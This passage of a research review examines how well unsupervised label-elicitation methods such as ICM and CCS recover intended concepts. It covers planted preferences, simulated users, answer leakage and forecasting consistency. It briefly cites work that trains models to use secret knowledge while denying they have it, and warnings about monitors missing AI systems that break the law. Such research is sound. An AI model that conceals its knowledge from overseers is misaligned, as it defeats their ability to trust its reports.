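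In the replication, labelling 256 items with a 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end graphics processors. Every change to the labels requires the model to predict the other labels again, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of items. Repeating the search many times to see how often it fails is therefore slow.

Wen and colleagues tested the stability of ICM by varying its starting labels, using the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on TruthfulQA. Random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs, and wrong ones lowered accuracy only moderately. They attribute this to the search's ability to revisit early labels and correct them.

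They also repeated their main experiments several times, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has therefore worked in more than one implementation, and the failed replication doesn't show that the published results were accidental.

The test of starting labels and the failed replication are compatible, because a search that recovers from bad starting labels can still decline later. In the test, which used TruthfulQA, the search recovered from bad starting labels, and the leaked consistency rule may have helped it do so. In the failed replication, which used Alpaca, the decline began after the search had reached good labels.

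Qiu and colleagues saw a milder version of this decline. They ran their own coherence search 100 times on 100 GSM8K questions with a 1-billion-parameter model. In the best configuration, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% over 40 rounds. Within each run, accuracy peaked at an average of 45.9%, usually around the middle. The highest of many noisy readings is partly luck, so the ten-point gap between peak and final accuracy overstates the decline. They still recommend stopping early when accuracy or another desired property begins to fall, which they say assumes someone can measure that property.

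A user can still detect some failures without gold labels. For example, counting the labels shows whether the search gave every item the same one. This check has little value on Alpaca once the consistency rule is applied, because the rule requires one comparison in each reversed pair to be labeled true and the other false, whatever concept the labels follow.

Comparing the labels from two separate runs puts an upper limit on their average accuracy, even when no correct answers are known. If the runs give different labels to a fraction d of the items, their average accuracy against any single answer key is at most 1 − d/2. For example, two runs that differ on 30% of items cannot average more than 85%. Agreement does not guarantee any minimum accuracy, because two runs can agree on every item and be wrong on all of them.

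## Experiments with preferences planted by the researchers

Unlike agreement between runs, a planted preference lets a researcher measure accuracy directly. The researcher fixes a rule, such as "the better poem is the one that mentions the sun", and builds items for which the rule gives exactly one answer. The researcher then gives the labelling method the items without the answers, and usually without the rule, and counts how many labels follow the rule.

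A score's meaning depends on whether the rule is in the prompt, what other features the items have, and whether the model could have learned the rule.

### The poems about the sun

To show a limit of ICM, Wen and colleagues designed a task they expected it to fail. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, and used tailored prompts and filtering to ensure that only one poem in each pair mentioned the sun. They always treated that poem as the preferred one. Llama 70B then labelled the pairs with ICM, told only to judge which poem is better. Its accuracy was no better than guessing.

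This failure was close to certain. If another researcher who dislikes the sun planted the opposite rule in the same pairs, ICM would return the same labels. The two researchers disagree on every pair, so each label is right for only one of them, and any method that gives both the same labels is limited to an average accuracy of 50% across the two.

The argument fixes only the average, so the result is still slightly informative. If Llama associated sunny poems with quality, ICM might have scored 70% for the researcher who likes the sun and 30% for the other. If the search had sorted the poems by whether they mention the sun, it would have scored close to 100% or 0%, depending on which of the two opposite labellings it found. A score near 50% in a single run is evidence against both possibilities. An average near 50% over several runs is weaker evidence, because a mix of runs at 100% and 0%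 can produce the same average.

Wen and colleagues conclude from the failure that ICM cannot elicit any concept that is not salient to the pretrained model. Their evidence for this is weak because they tested one task with one prompt and never varied salience. A useful comparison would have kept the same poems and asked which one mentions the sun. Llama could presumably answer that, and a high score would have shown that the failure came from the missing instruction rather than from the poems or the search.

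The poems show that ICM can't recover a preference when neither the prompt nor the model's training contains any clue to it, and no other method without labels could do so either. The test also provides little evidence about subjective tasks in general. Many tastes are common enough for a model to have learned them from text, as ICM's result on Alpaca suggests. ICM can also fail when every answer is an objective fact. If "better" secretly meant "contains an even number of words" in pairs of maths solutions, ICM would have no way to find the rule.

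### Features that compete with the right answer

In February 2026, Canavan and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model to test for a more worrying failure, in which the prompt specifies the target but the labels follow something else. This failure is more worrying because most users do say what they want.

The researchers used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM. It needs much less computation and reuses the model's own predictions as examples. Shrivastava and colleagues had found that the two methods give labels of similar accuracy. But methods with similar accuracy on ordinary benchmarks may fail in different ways, so the results are only indirect evidence about ICM. A shared weakness is plausible because both methods favour labels that the model can predict from other labels. The other methods tested included CCS, probes built from principal components, and an "easy-to-hard"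 probe, which learns from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger.

One dataset paired correct maths solutions with incorrect ones. The researchers picked one solution in each pair at random and gave it an extra feature. In one version, the prompt said that a professor had reached the same answer as the chosen solution. In another, the chosen solution had additional exclamation marks, question marks and full stops. In a third, it was written in the past or future tense. The prompt always asked which response was more correct. Because the choice was random, none of these features gave any information about which solution was correct.

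Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the dataset included the professor's agreement, compared with the unmodified dataset. Most stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy with the punctuation, and within 2 points with the altered tense.

These drops understate how often the labels follow the added feature, because following it gives the right answer half the time. Suppose a method is normally 80% accurate, follows the professor on a fraction f of the pairs, and labels the rest as accurately as before. Its accuracy becomes 0.8(1 − f) + 0.5f, a drop of 0.3f. A 10-point drop then means the method followed the professor on a third of the pairs.

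Canavan and colleagues hypothesise that the professor's agreement did the most harm because it was the most salient feature. This is reasonable, but their only measure of salience here is the drop that salience is supposed to explain. Another possible explanation is that, outside this dataset, a professor's opinion is good evidence about a maths problem, so a model that gives it some weight is not obviously making a mistake. Punctuation and tense, which did much less harm, provide no such evidence.

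An earlier study, *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), measured salience more directly. It gave GPT-3 models labelled examples in which two features predicted the labels equally well, to see which one they would use. The models strongly preferred sentiment to shallow features such as punctuation. Adding an instruction, or using label words that named the intended feature, could shift the choice, but strong preferences were hard to overcome.

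Canavan and colleagues found the same resistance to instructions in two datasets that already had rival sets of labels. One contains political statements with uncorrelated labels for factual correctness and political leaning. Every method's labels matched leaning better than correctness when the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, and all but those from ensembles of principal-component probes still did when it asked whether the statement was factually correct.

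The labels may match leaning partly because a statement's wording often reveals its leaning, while checking the statement takes knowledge that a small model may not have. But a model that merely lacked the facts would produce labels that matched neither leaning nor correctness. Because leaning and correctness are uncorrelated, a match with leaning means that the methods picked up the wrong concept.

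The other dataset contains comments from a news site. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, the labels from most methods matched toxicity about as well as they matched explicitness, or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, the stand-in for ICM, which followed the instruction on the comments but not on the political statements. A method that does well on one pair of competing features may therefore do poorly on another.

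### Confidence about claims with no agreed answer

The same researchers also deliberately included items with no correct answer by mixing normative political claims with maths solutions. One claim is about whether the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental liberty. GPT-4o mini wrote a question for each claim and adjusted the claims so that none could be objectively right or wrong. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then gave every item a truth score. For the prompting methods, this score is the log probability of "True" minus that of "False".

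Canavan and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well the scores ranked the maths solutions. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If two correct solutions score 4 and 1, and two incorrect ones score 2 and −3, the correct solution scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75.

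AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can have a perfect AUROC whether its scores are cautious or extreme. Canavan and colleagues therefore added a measure of relative confidence. With G for the maths scores, P for the political scores and μ for the average of each group, it is

½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Suppose half the maths scores are +3 and half are −3, so their variance is 9. If half the political scores are +0.5 and half are −0.5, relative confidence is 97%. If the political scores are also half +3 and half −3, relative confidence is 50%, and we can't tell from the scores that the political claims lack an answer.

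Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached 60% on relative confidence. When the two groups have the same average score, 60% means the political scores spread about 82% as widely as the maths scores.

The measure also falls when the groups have different averages, so a low value does not always mean overconfidence about individual claims. CCS mainly separated the items by the dataset they came from. Bootstrapped prompting was more clearly overconfident. It ranked the maths solutions well but also gave confident scores to the political claims. A probe trained on labels, with a target of 0.5 for every political claim, did well on both measures. The model's activations therefore contain enough information for a probe to treat the two groups differently, although it could do this just by recognising political text. Canavan and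 colleagues acknowledge that this makes the mixture unrealistic.

A confident label on a matter of taste is therefore not evidence that the item has one right answer. A user couldn't rely on these scores to find the poems that readers disagree about.

### Beliefs planted in the model

In the sun-poem test, the model had no way of knowing the rule. Researchers can avoid this problem by first training the rule into the model and then testing whether a method recovers it.

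In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built 12 datasets of yes/no questions, each with correct labels and a set of systematically wrong ones. They fine-tuned eight models on each dataset, 96 in all, to answer correctly when the name in the prompt was Alice and to make a particular kind of mistake when it was Bob. In the addition dataset, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 23 + 45 = 68 and accepts 23 + 45 = 78. In another dataset, he takes the most populous city in a region to be its capital.

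The researchers then trained probes on the models' activations to see whether they could find the correct answer even when the model was answering as Bob. In the hardest test with labels, probes were trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. A probe trained to imitate Bob had an AUROC of 0.53 against the correct answers, and a probe trained on Alice's correct labels reached 0.87 on her own hard questions. The best probe transferred from Alice to Bob reached 0.79, about 75% of the way from 0.53 to 0.87.

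CCS and a related method based on principal components each closed 54% of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions. Neither method needs labels, so both could also train on every question, including Bob's and the hard ones, as their designers intended. CCS then closed only 15% of the gap and the other method 36%, even though the researchers used Alice's labels to choose each probe's direction. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods did not benefit directly from being unsupervised. Both methods did better when people had already restricted the training set to easy questions in a truthful context.

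Two features of this experiment would improve tests of planted preferences. For some comparisons, Mallen and colleagues scored only the questions on which Alice and Bob disagree, because the other questions can't show which of them a probe follows. An AUROC of 1 then means that the probe follows Alice, and 0 means that it follows Bob. They also compared their probes with ten million random ones. Some random probes did fairly well after the researchers used labels to choose the better of each probe's two directions, so a fairly good score doesn't necessarily mean that training found anything.

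The results depended on how the researchers planted the beliefs and worded the questions. The best probe closed 76% of the gap in models given a light form of fine-tuning and 69% in models where fine-tuning had changed all the parameters. For one model, CCS closed 67% of the gap with a single prompt format and none with a mixture of formats. Beliefs a model acquires from ordinary text may be easier or harder to find than beliefs attached to a name by fine-tuning.

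In similar later work, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a piece of knowledge, such as the user's gender, while denying that they had it. They scored techniques for uncovering this knowledge by whether each one helped another model guess it.

The design would work for tastes as well as facts. A researcher could fine-tune a model on poem choices in which Alice prefers the sun and Bob prefers the rain, and then run ICM on new pairs. ICM could pass this test, unlike the sun-poem test. If the prompt names Alice or Bob, the labels should match that person's taste. If it names neither, there is no right answer, but the labels would show which taste the model defaults to.

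### Simulated users

Research on personalised chatbots uses planted preferences on a larger scale, in the form of simulated users. In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) build these users from ten existing reward models. The dataset has 10,402 open-ended prompts with eight good replies to each. A simulated user's score for a reply is a weighted sum of the ten reward models' scores:

R(x, y) = w₁·RM₁(x, y) + … + w₁₀·RM₁₀(x, y)

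Here x is the prompt and y is the reply. Each user has different weights, which add up to 1. The user's favourite is the reply with the highest score. A researcher can create any number of users by drawing new weights, and knows each user's exact preferences.

Zollo and colleagues compared their weighted users with personas created by the more common technique, which is to describe a person and ask a model what that person would prefer. One reply won a majority of the weighted users on only about half of the prompts, compared with close to 90% for 500 described personas. The weighted users are a harder test for any method that gives everyone the same labels, because no single choice could satisfy more than half of them on about half of the prompts.

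The simulated users are only partly realistic, and Zollo and colleagues do not claim that they depict human behaviour with high fidelity. As a group, their survey answers were closer to the spread of American opinion than those of several older language models. But a group can have a realistic spread of opinion even if no member resembles a real person. The users are also simple, because the weights on the ten reward models add up to 1 and so nine numbers describe a user completely. A method given the ten reward models could identify a user from far fewer answers than it might need for a human reader.

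In *PERSONA*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) started from census records instead, creating 1,586 synthetic people with demographic details, personality traits and quirks. To assign preferences, they had GPT-4 answer a question without seeing the person's profile, then rewrite its answer to suit the profile. The dataset records the rewritten answer as the one the person prefers. When GPT-4 played the person and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewritten one 96% of the time.

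That figure is weaker support than it looks, because the same model wrote and judged both answers. The preferred answer is also always the rewritten one, so a method that could recognise rewriting would score almost perfectly without using the profile. Comparing answers rewritten for two different people would remove this shortcut.

Castricato and colleagues also had 80 people each imitate one of 20 personas. Cohen's kappa between their choices and GPT-4's was mostly 0.6 to 0.8, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is good evidence that people and GPT-4 read a written profile in similar ways. But the participants were guessing what someone else would like, so the result doesn't show that a real person who fits the profile would make the same choices.

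*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with the people they were meant to represent. 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots and ranked them. The researchers then had GPT-4o play each participant, using that person's demographic details, self-described values and stated wishes for how an AI should behave. GPT-4o ranked the chatbots either after reading the participant's own conversations or after holding new ones itself.

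| Who ranks the four chatbots | Picks the participant's favourite | Kendall's τ with the participant's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 25% | 0 |
| GPT-4o after its own conversations | 32.3% | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o reading the participant's conversations | 40.1% | 0.22 |
| The participant, through separate ratings | 68.8% | 0.57 |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The bottom row compares two ways of asking the same person in the same session, so it shows roughly how consistent the participants were. On both measures, the simulations scored much closer to random than to the participants' own consistency.

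Yet the simulations recovered the overall popularity of the four chatbots almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.99. Simulated users may therefore be adequate for comparing products across a population but poor substitutes for any one person. A method that recovers a simulated person's preferences has recovered the preferences GPT-4o generated for that person, which may differ from the person's own.

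Researchers still use simulated people in this way. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) trains a system to tailor fact-checking explanations to individual readers, using preferences from models that play those readers. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) gives simulated users hidden preferences and tests whether a model can uncover them in conversation. Models generally could, though their success varied considerably by task. *DeepPersona* (2025) generates much more detailed profiles, which improved the match with survey answers, but the preferences still come from a model.

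### A more informative test

The experiments so far suggest a design that would improve on the sun poems. Suppose a researcher writes 200 pairs of poems. In each pair, exactly one poem is happier, exactly one rhymes, and exactly one mentions the sun. Each feature defines a rule under which the poem that has it is better. In 50 pairs, all three rules favour the same poem. In another 50, happiness favours one poem while rhyme and the sun favour the other. In the third 50, only rhyme differs from the other two, and in the last 50, only the sun does. The researcher also shuffles the order of the poems in each pair, so that always choosing the poem on the left does no better than chance.

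Any two rules then conflict on exactly 100 of the 200 pairs, and the pattern of scores identifies what the labels follow.

| What the labels follow | Match with "happier" | Match with "rhymes" | Match with "mentions the sun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Rhyme | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| The sun | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| The poem with at least two of the features | 75% | 75% | 75% |
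| Coin tosses | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

The fourth row shows why researchers need to plant more than one rule. A researcher who had planted only the sun rule would see 75% and might conclude that the method had partly recovered it, even though the method had given the sun no special weight.

The researcher should rank the features by salience before running the method, to avoid inferring salience from the results it is meant to explain. The approach of *Measuring Inductive Biases* would work. The researcher shows the model labelled examples in which the happier poem always rhymes, then asks about pairs where happiness and rhyme conflict. Repeating this for each pair of features gives a ranking that is independent of the method's results.

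The test needs four kinds of run. In the first, the prompt asks only which poem is better. No rule is correct here, but scoring a single run against all three rules shows what the method does by default. In each of the other three, the prompt states one of the rules, so the model can work out the right answer. If the prompt says that the better poem is the one that mentions the sun and the labels still follow happiness, the method has failed even though it had the information it needed. Comparing the labels with zero-shot answers to the same prompt shows whether the search caused the failure, since a model might follow the instruction on single pairs but stop following it once it begins to learn from its own labels.

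A baseline with random labels is also necessary. Canavan and colleagues put randomly labelled examples in the prompt, which shows the model the format of the task without teaching it any rule. If the model learns no more from ICM's labels than from random ones, the search has added nothing.

With 200 pairs, the standard error of a score near 50% is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. Guessing would therefore score between about 43% and 57% in 95% of experiments. On the 100 pairs where two particular rules conflict, the range widens to about 40% to 60%. Each pair also appears in reverse order because of ICM's consistency rule, but this doesn't make 400 independent items, since the label for one order determines the label for the other.

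Two hundred pairs are enough to tell whether labels follow a rule closely, but not to detect small effects. If accuracy fell from 80% to 70% between two separate sets of 200 pairs, the drop would be about 2.3 times its standard error. A two-point drop, the largest that altered tense caused for most methods, would be too small to distinguish from sampling error. Using the same pairs in both conditions would help, because the hard pairs would then affect both scores.

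If the researcher scores each labelling both as given and with the labels swapped, and keeps the higher score, as with CCS, random labels on 200 pairs will average nearly 53% instead of 50%. The researcher must therefore score the random baseline the same way.

The search adds a larger uncertainty. ICM chooses its labels together, so one run may label all the pairs by happiness and another may label them all by rhyme. The figure of 3.5 points covers only the variation due to which pairs the researcher wrote, so the researcher should also repeat the search and report every run separately.

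### Whether planted rules are too clean

One objection to all these tests is that real tastes are messier than planted rules. Ann may like sunny poems in winter, dislike them when they rhyme badly, and choose differently on a second reading. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) tests how people and models choose between two possible readings of a task. It acknowledges that a controlled study leaves out much of the messiness of real ambiguity, and that a real task may have any number of possible readings. Simulated users raise a similar concern. *Whose Personae?* (2025) reviewed 63 studies that used synthetic personas and found that only 35% explicitly discussed how representative the personas were.

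The objection that planted rules are simpler than real tastes is strong against a high score but much weaker against a low one. A method that follows "the happier poem is better" when told to may still fail for a person whose taste nobody can put in one sentence. But if a method fails to apply even one simple rule stated in the prompt, that refutes the claim that it labels whatever the prompt asks for. To defend the method, someone would have to argue that real tastes are easier to follow than the planted rule.

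Planted preferences are sometimes easier to recover than real ones, but the sun poems were harder than many real tastes because nobody could guess the rule. ICM's failure on them shows that it cannot recover every preference, which Wen and colleagues never claimed it could do. The results on political statements are more damaging, because the prompt named the target and factual correctness is the kind of concept these methods should elicit. Even so, those results apply only to the methods that Canavan and colleagues ran, on a small model, and they count against ICM only if bootstrapped prompting is a fair substitute for it.

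Researchers can make planted preferences messier. They could reverse the rule on a random 10% of pairs to imitate an inconsistent reader, or make each simulated reader prefer a different mixture of several features, as Zollo and colleagues do. But they would still be choosing from features they had thought of, and a real reader may care about something that no researcher put in the poems.

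## Tests on questions whose answers exist but people cannot judge

A researcher can use real questions instead of planting a rule. People answer these questions badly, but the correct answers are on record, and the researcher withholds them until scoring. The questions stand in for tasks where nobody has the answers, such as finding flaws in code that no reviewer can spot.

### Guessing an author's gender

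Wen and colleagues used blog posts whose writers had reported their gender. Each item pairs a post by a man with a post by a woman, and the model has to pick the one more likely to be by a man.

Five freelancers, all native speakers with a lot of experience in reading and writing, labelled 48 training pairs and 100 test pairs. They were right 53.8% of the time on the training pairs and 60% on the test pairs. Llama scored 79.7% with ICM's labels, 80.5% with gold labels and 77.0% with labels from GPT-4o.

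The human figure is less precise than the others because its standard error, with 100 pairs, could be as large as 5 points. It also seems to be an average over individuals. A majority vote on 48 training pairs could give 52.1% or 54.2% but not 53.8%, which matches 129 correct answers out of 240, or five answers per pair. If five people were each right 60% of the time and made errors independently, their majority vote would be right 68% of the time. That is still well below the model's 80%, so the model beat these annotators, although a specialist in writing style might do better.

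Shrivastava and colleagues repeated the baselines in 2026 and found much less to elicit. The model scored about 75% zero-shot, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. Prompting with many gold labels gave about 78% instead of 80%. The gap between zero-shot and many-label prompting therefore shrank from about 15 points to 3.

Shrivastava and colleagues are not sure why their figures differ, but they suspect the prompt format. The original prompts ended in a stray space. Llama's vocabulary usually joins a space to the word after it, so in its training text a separate space mostly comes before a number. The model continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but with an extra space at the end it begins a distance in kilometres. Removing the space improved zero-shot accuracy only slightly, so the space may not explain the whole ten-point difference.

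On the newer figures, the model beat the annotators by about 15 points without any elicitation method, so most of its advantage over people comes from pretraining. If no method can beat gold-label prompting, ICM could add only about 3 points. Even with 1,000 test pairs, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, so the task can hardly distinguish a good elicitation method from a mediocre one. One round of bootstrapping matched prompting with gold labels.

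### How withheld answers leak back

The test is fair only if nothing the method receives depends on the answers, and even the items can depend on them. Someone had to look up the authors' genders to pair each post by a man with one by a woman. A user with unlabelled posts could only pair them at random. If half the authors were men, about half of those pairs would have two authors of the same gender and so no right answer.

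The leak in the TruthfulQA consistency rule was more serious. Wen and colleagues describe a rule that two different answers cannot both be true, which would not have needed gold labels. But the actual rule grouped responses by their gold labels, so a question with five proposed answers had two permitted labellings instead of 32, and one of the two was entirely correct. If the model judged each answer correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors, choosing the permitted labelling that matched more of its guesses would raise its accuracy to 84%.

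The rule can also help a model that has no information about the question. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that if the proposed answers are all false and contradict one another, the contradictions alone may make the all-true labelling less predictable, which favours the correct, all-false labelling.

When Wen and colleagues removed the consistency rule, ICM's results on TruthfulQA became only moderately worse, which suggests that the leak was not the main reason for its success there.

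Researchers also leak answers when they choose between versions of a method by looking at the scores. Canavan and colleagues gave each unsupervised probe whichever direction had the higher AUROC, and used the layer on which CCS did best on ordinary GSM8K. Wen and colleagues compared ICM's scores with CCS scores that had benefited from similar choices. Such choices can make guessing look slightly better than chance. On the 933 Alpaca test items, a guessing probe's score has a standard error of 1.6 points. If a researcher trained ten independent guessing probes and kept the best one in its better direction, it would score about 53% on average, which is what CCS scored. The layers of one model are not independent, so CCS was not necessarily guessing, but its 53% is no evidence that it found anything.

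Choosing a prompt because it worked on a known task has a similar effect. Picking the best of ten prompts passes on at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. But a single bit can reverse every answer, as when a researcher picks a probe's direction, so even a small leak can greatly change accuracy. To avoid this, researchers can fix the prompt, layer and direction on other tasks and consult the withheld answers only once.

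### Answers in the pretraining text

A model may also have read the answers during pretraining. Wen and colleagues could not check this, because they had no access to Llama's pretraining text, but they give several reasons to worry less about it:

- The Llama base models had low zero-shot scores on the three main benchmarks.
- The GSM8K and TruthfulQA items had a different format from the original benchmarks.
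- Earlier work found that Qwen models improve on benchmarks even when their training rewards are random, which suggests that they had seen the answers. Llama models do not.
- Claude 4 Sonnet's pretraining text did not include the data for another experiment, in which ICM's labels helped to train a chat assistant.

The low zero-shot scores are weak evidence that the model hadn't memorised the answers. ICM is useful only if a model can contain information that doesn't show up in its zero-shot answers, and that information could include memorised answers. The argument also doesn't apply to the gender task, where zero-shot accuracy was well above chance. Changing the format does little to rule out memorisation, since a model that has memorised the right solution to a maths problem can use it to reject a wrong one.

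The comparison with Qwen is more persuasive, though indirect. The assistant experiment avoids contamination most convincingly, but its final score came from another reward model rather than recorded answers. None of this rules out that Llama was trained on the blog posts. The collection dates from 2006 and researchers use it widely, so the pretraining text may include the posts and information about their authors.

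### Answers that arrive later

A model cannot have memorised an answer that does not exist yet. Researchers can record its forecasts now and measure their accuracy once the outcomes are known.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested whether consistency predicts accuracy. They asked language models for the probabilities of logically related events, such as one candidate winning an election and anyone else winning it. For each set of forecasts, they calculated the profit a bettor could guarantee by exploiting the contradictions and compared it with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower Brier scores are better. For example, a forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't.

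Models with fewer contradictions tended to forecast better. The correlation was 0.62 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.49 on questions generated from news articles, but it varied a lot between checks. It was 0.92 and 0.71, respectively, for a check on conditional probabilities, and 0.60 and −0.36 for the check that the probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 100%. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few forecasters and that better models may be better at both forecasting and avoiding contradictions.

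ICM maximises consistency as well as measuring it, so their other experiment, in which they adjusted GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove contradictions, is more relevant. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably more accurate. A forecaster can pass several of the checks perfectly by answering 50% to every question.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested several corrections on forecasts by GPT-5.1, a more recent model, with access to web search. The 1,587 test questions were all released after the training cutoffs of the models involved, and the search returned only sources from before each question's release.

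| Change to the forecasts | Uses known outcomes? | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | No | −2.8% |
| GPT-5.1 reconciles the forecasts itself | No | +4.0% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | No | −6.6% |
| Smaller model trained for accuracy and consistency | Yes | −9.3% |
| The same model trained without the consistency goal | Yes | −9.7% |

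Enforcing consistency helped less than averaging repeated forecasts. In the trained model, the consistency goal removed many more contradictions but did not significantly change accuracy.

The smallest correction that makes inconsistent forecasts consistent always reduces their total squared error. Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, which is inconsistent. The correction sets both to 45%. This lowers the sum of the two squared errors whatever happens in the election, because the real outcome is always consistent and the correction moves the forecasts closer to every consistent outcome. One forecast can still get worse. If the candidate loses, the squared error of the 40% forecast rises from 0.16 to about 0.20.

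ICM's labels have no such guarantee because each is either true or false. If a model labels both "A beats B" and "B beats A" true, exactly one label is right. Changing one label to remove the contradiction makes either both right or both wrong.

Researchers can also record consistency scores now and compare them with accuracy later. Paleka and colleagues released 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) measures contradictions in predictions of stock returns and includes examples with events that have not yet resolved.

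### Predicting the results of research

Experts find the outcomes of experiments hard to judge, so these are closer to the questions for which people want label-free methods. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models descriptions of two research ideas and asked which would do better on a set of benchmarks. Their paper, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, has the same lead researcher as the ICM paper. In every test pair, at least one idea appeared after the base model's training data ended.

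On 45 pairs about language models, the majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%). A version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 past results and given a tool for searching papers, was right on 29 (64.4%). The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, got 27 right in total, so the sample is too small to show how far the system surpasses good researchers. The system scored 77% on the full set of 1,585 pairs and 63.6% on comparisons from unpublished projects, whose results could not have leaked.

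This method uses known results as labels, but the task would also suit a label-free method. Fine-tuning on those results raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by about 26 points, from about 51%, compared with a gain of 3 points from labels on the gender task in the re-run. Training the model on its own reasoning didn't help, even though Wen, Si and colleagues used the known results to discard reasoning that led to a wrong prediction.

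A researcher could have ICM label pairs of ideas that people are still testing, publish the labels, and score them when the results come out. None of these studies of forecasts and research results does this with ICM. A low score would not necessarily mean that ICM had failed to elicit what the model knows, because GPT-4.1 may have learned new things from the 6,000 past results, and a method that only elicits existing knowledge could not add them.

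### What the stand-in and the target must share

Two tasks that people cannot judge can still differ in whether the model had correct answers to learn from. Llama can probably judge an author's gender because people often sign what they write, so its pretraining text contains many posts that reveal it. The model could learn from these answers even though the annotators had never studied them. But nobody has written down the location of a flaw that every reviewer has missed. A stand-in task always has recorded answers, and the model may be able to do the task only because it learned from those answers or similar ones.

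The mix of answers can also differ between tasks. Gender prediction has one man in every pair, but someone looking for malicious code will mostly have harmless examples. Canavan and colleagues tested this with sequences of computer commands. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no unsupervised method reached an AUROC above 0.75. A probe trained instead on easy, labelled statements about numbers reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model. The effect of imbalance is hard to predict. On maths solutions, CCS did as well as usual or better when every training solution was wrong, but significantly worse when every one was right.

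The kind of mistake people make matters even more. The blog annotators were close to guessing, so they showed no sign of sharing a strong but false theory. In the mid-nineteenth century, by contrast, many physicians believed that foul air caused cholera. Suppose a model trained only on text from that time had to label 100 medical claims as true or false. If it gave each label in the set that fits the foul-air theory a probability of 0.9, that set's mutual predictability would be about −10.5. The set of correct labels, at a probability of 0.7 each, would score about −35.7. Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM would score the wrong set higher.

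The physicians would also have approved of the wrong labels. Canavan and colleagues warn of such unnoticed failures in uses like detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would miss. Shrivastava and colleagues expect that simple elicitation techniques may fail where consistent and salient human beliefs are wrong. TruthfulQA includes popular misconceptions, but people have already corrected these in writing, and a model can learn from the corrections.

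Overall accuracy can hide a method's tendency to repeat popular mistakes. Suppose people get 60 of 100 items right and a method gets 80 right. The method must be right on at least 20 of the 40 items that people get wrong, but it could be right on all 40. Researchers could report accuracy separately for items where most people give the same wrong answer. A method that follows popular belief would score close to zero on those items, however well it did on the rest.

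Researchers could turn the cholera example into an experiment by training a model only on text written before a discovery, having ICM label claims about the subject, and scoring the labels against what people later learned. There might be too little old text to train a capable model, and the test would cover only mistakes that people have since discovered.

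## Comparison with ratings that individual people gave

No later discovery will settle which of two poems Ann should prefer. The nearest thing to a correct answer is her own held-out ratings.

Suppose Ann reads 50 pairs of poems and picks the better one in each. The researcher gives the model the 50 pairs and a description of Ann, but not her choices. The method labels the pairs on her behalf, and its accuracy is the share of labels that match her choices. The researcher repeats this with many other readers and averages the accuracies. Ann's description has to come from a source other than her 50 choices, because a summary of them, such as "prefers short, sad poems", would leak the answers into the prompt.

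### What the labels have to beat

An accuracy of 70% means little without something to compare it with. Suppose that in every pair, 70% of readers prefer the same poem. A method that always picks the popular poem then matches a randomly chosen reader 70% of the time, without any information about that reader. No method that gives everyone the same labels can do better on average. If a method beats the majority's answer by more than sampling error, the descriptions must have improved some labels.

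Agreement with another reader's choices gives a lower baseline. In the same example, two readers agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of pairs if their tastes are otherwise unrelated. The researcher can also score the labels made for Ann against Ben's choices, and those made for Ben against Ann's choices. If the swapped scores are as high as the originals, the labels contain nothing specific to either reader.

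The researcher should also run the method with details removed from the description, for example leaving only Ann's age and sex, and then with no description. The model and the poems stay the same, so any loss of accuracy comes from the missing details.

### How consistent people are with themselves

Ann won't match her own choices perfectly either. The earlier example of a reader who departs from her settled preference one time in ten extends to any probability q, if each departure is independent of her other answers. Two of her answers to one pair agree if both follow her preference or both depart from it:

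retest agreement = (1 − q)² + q²

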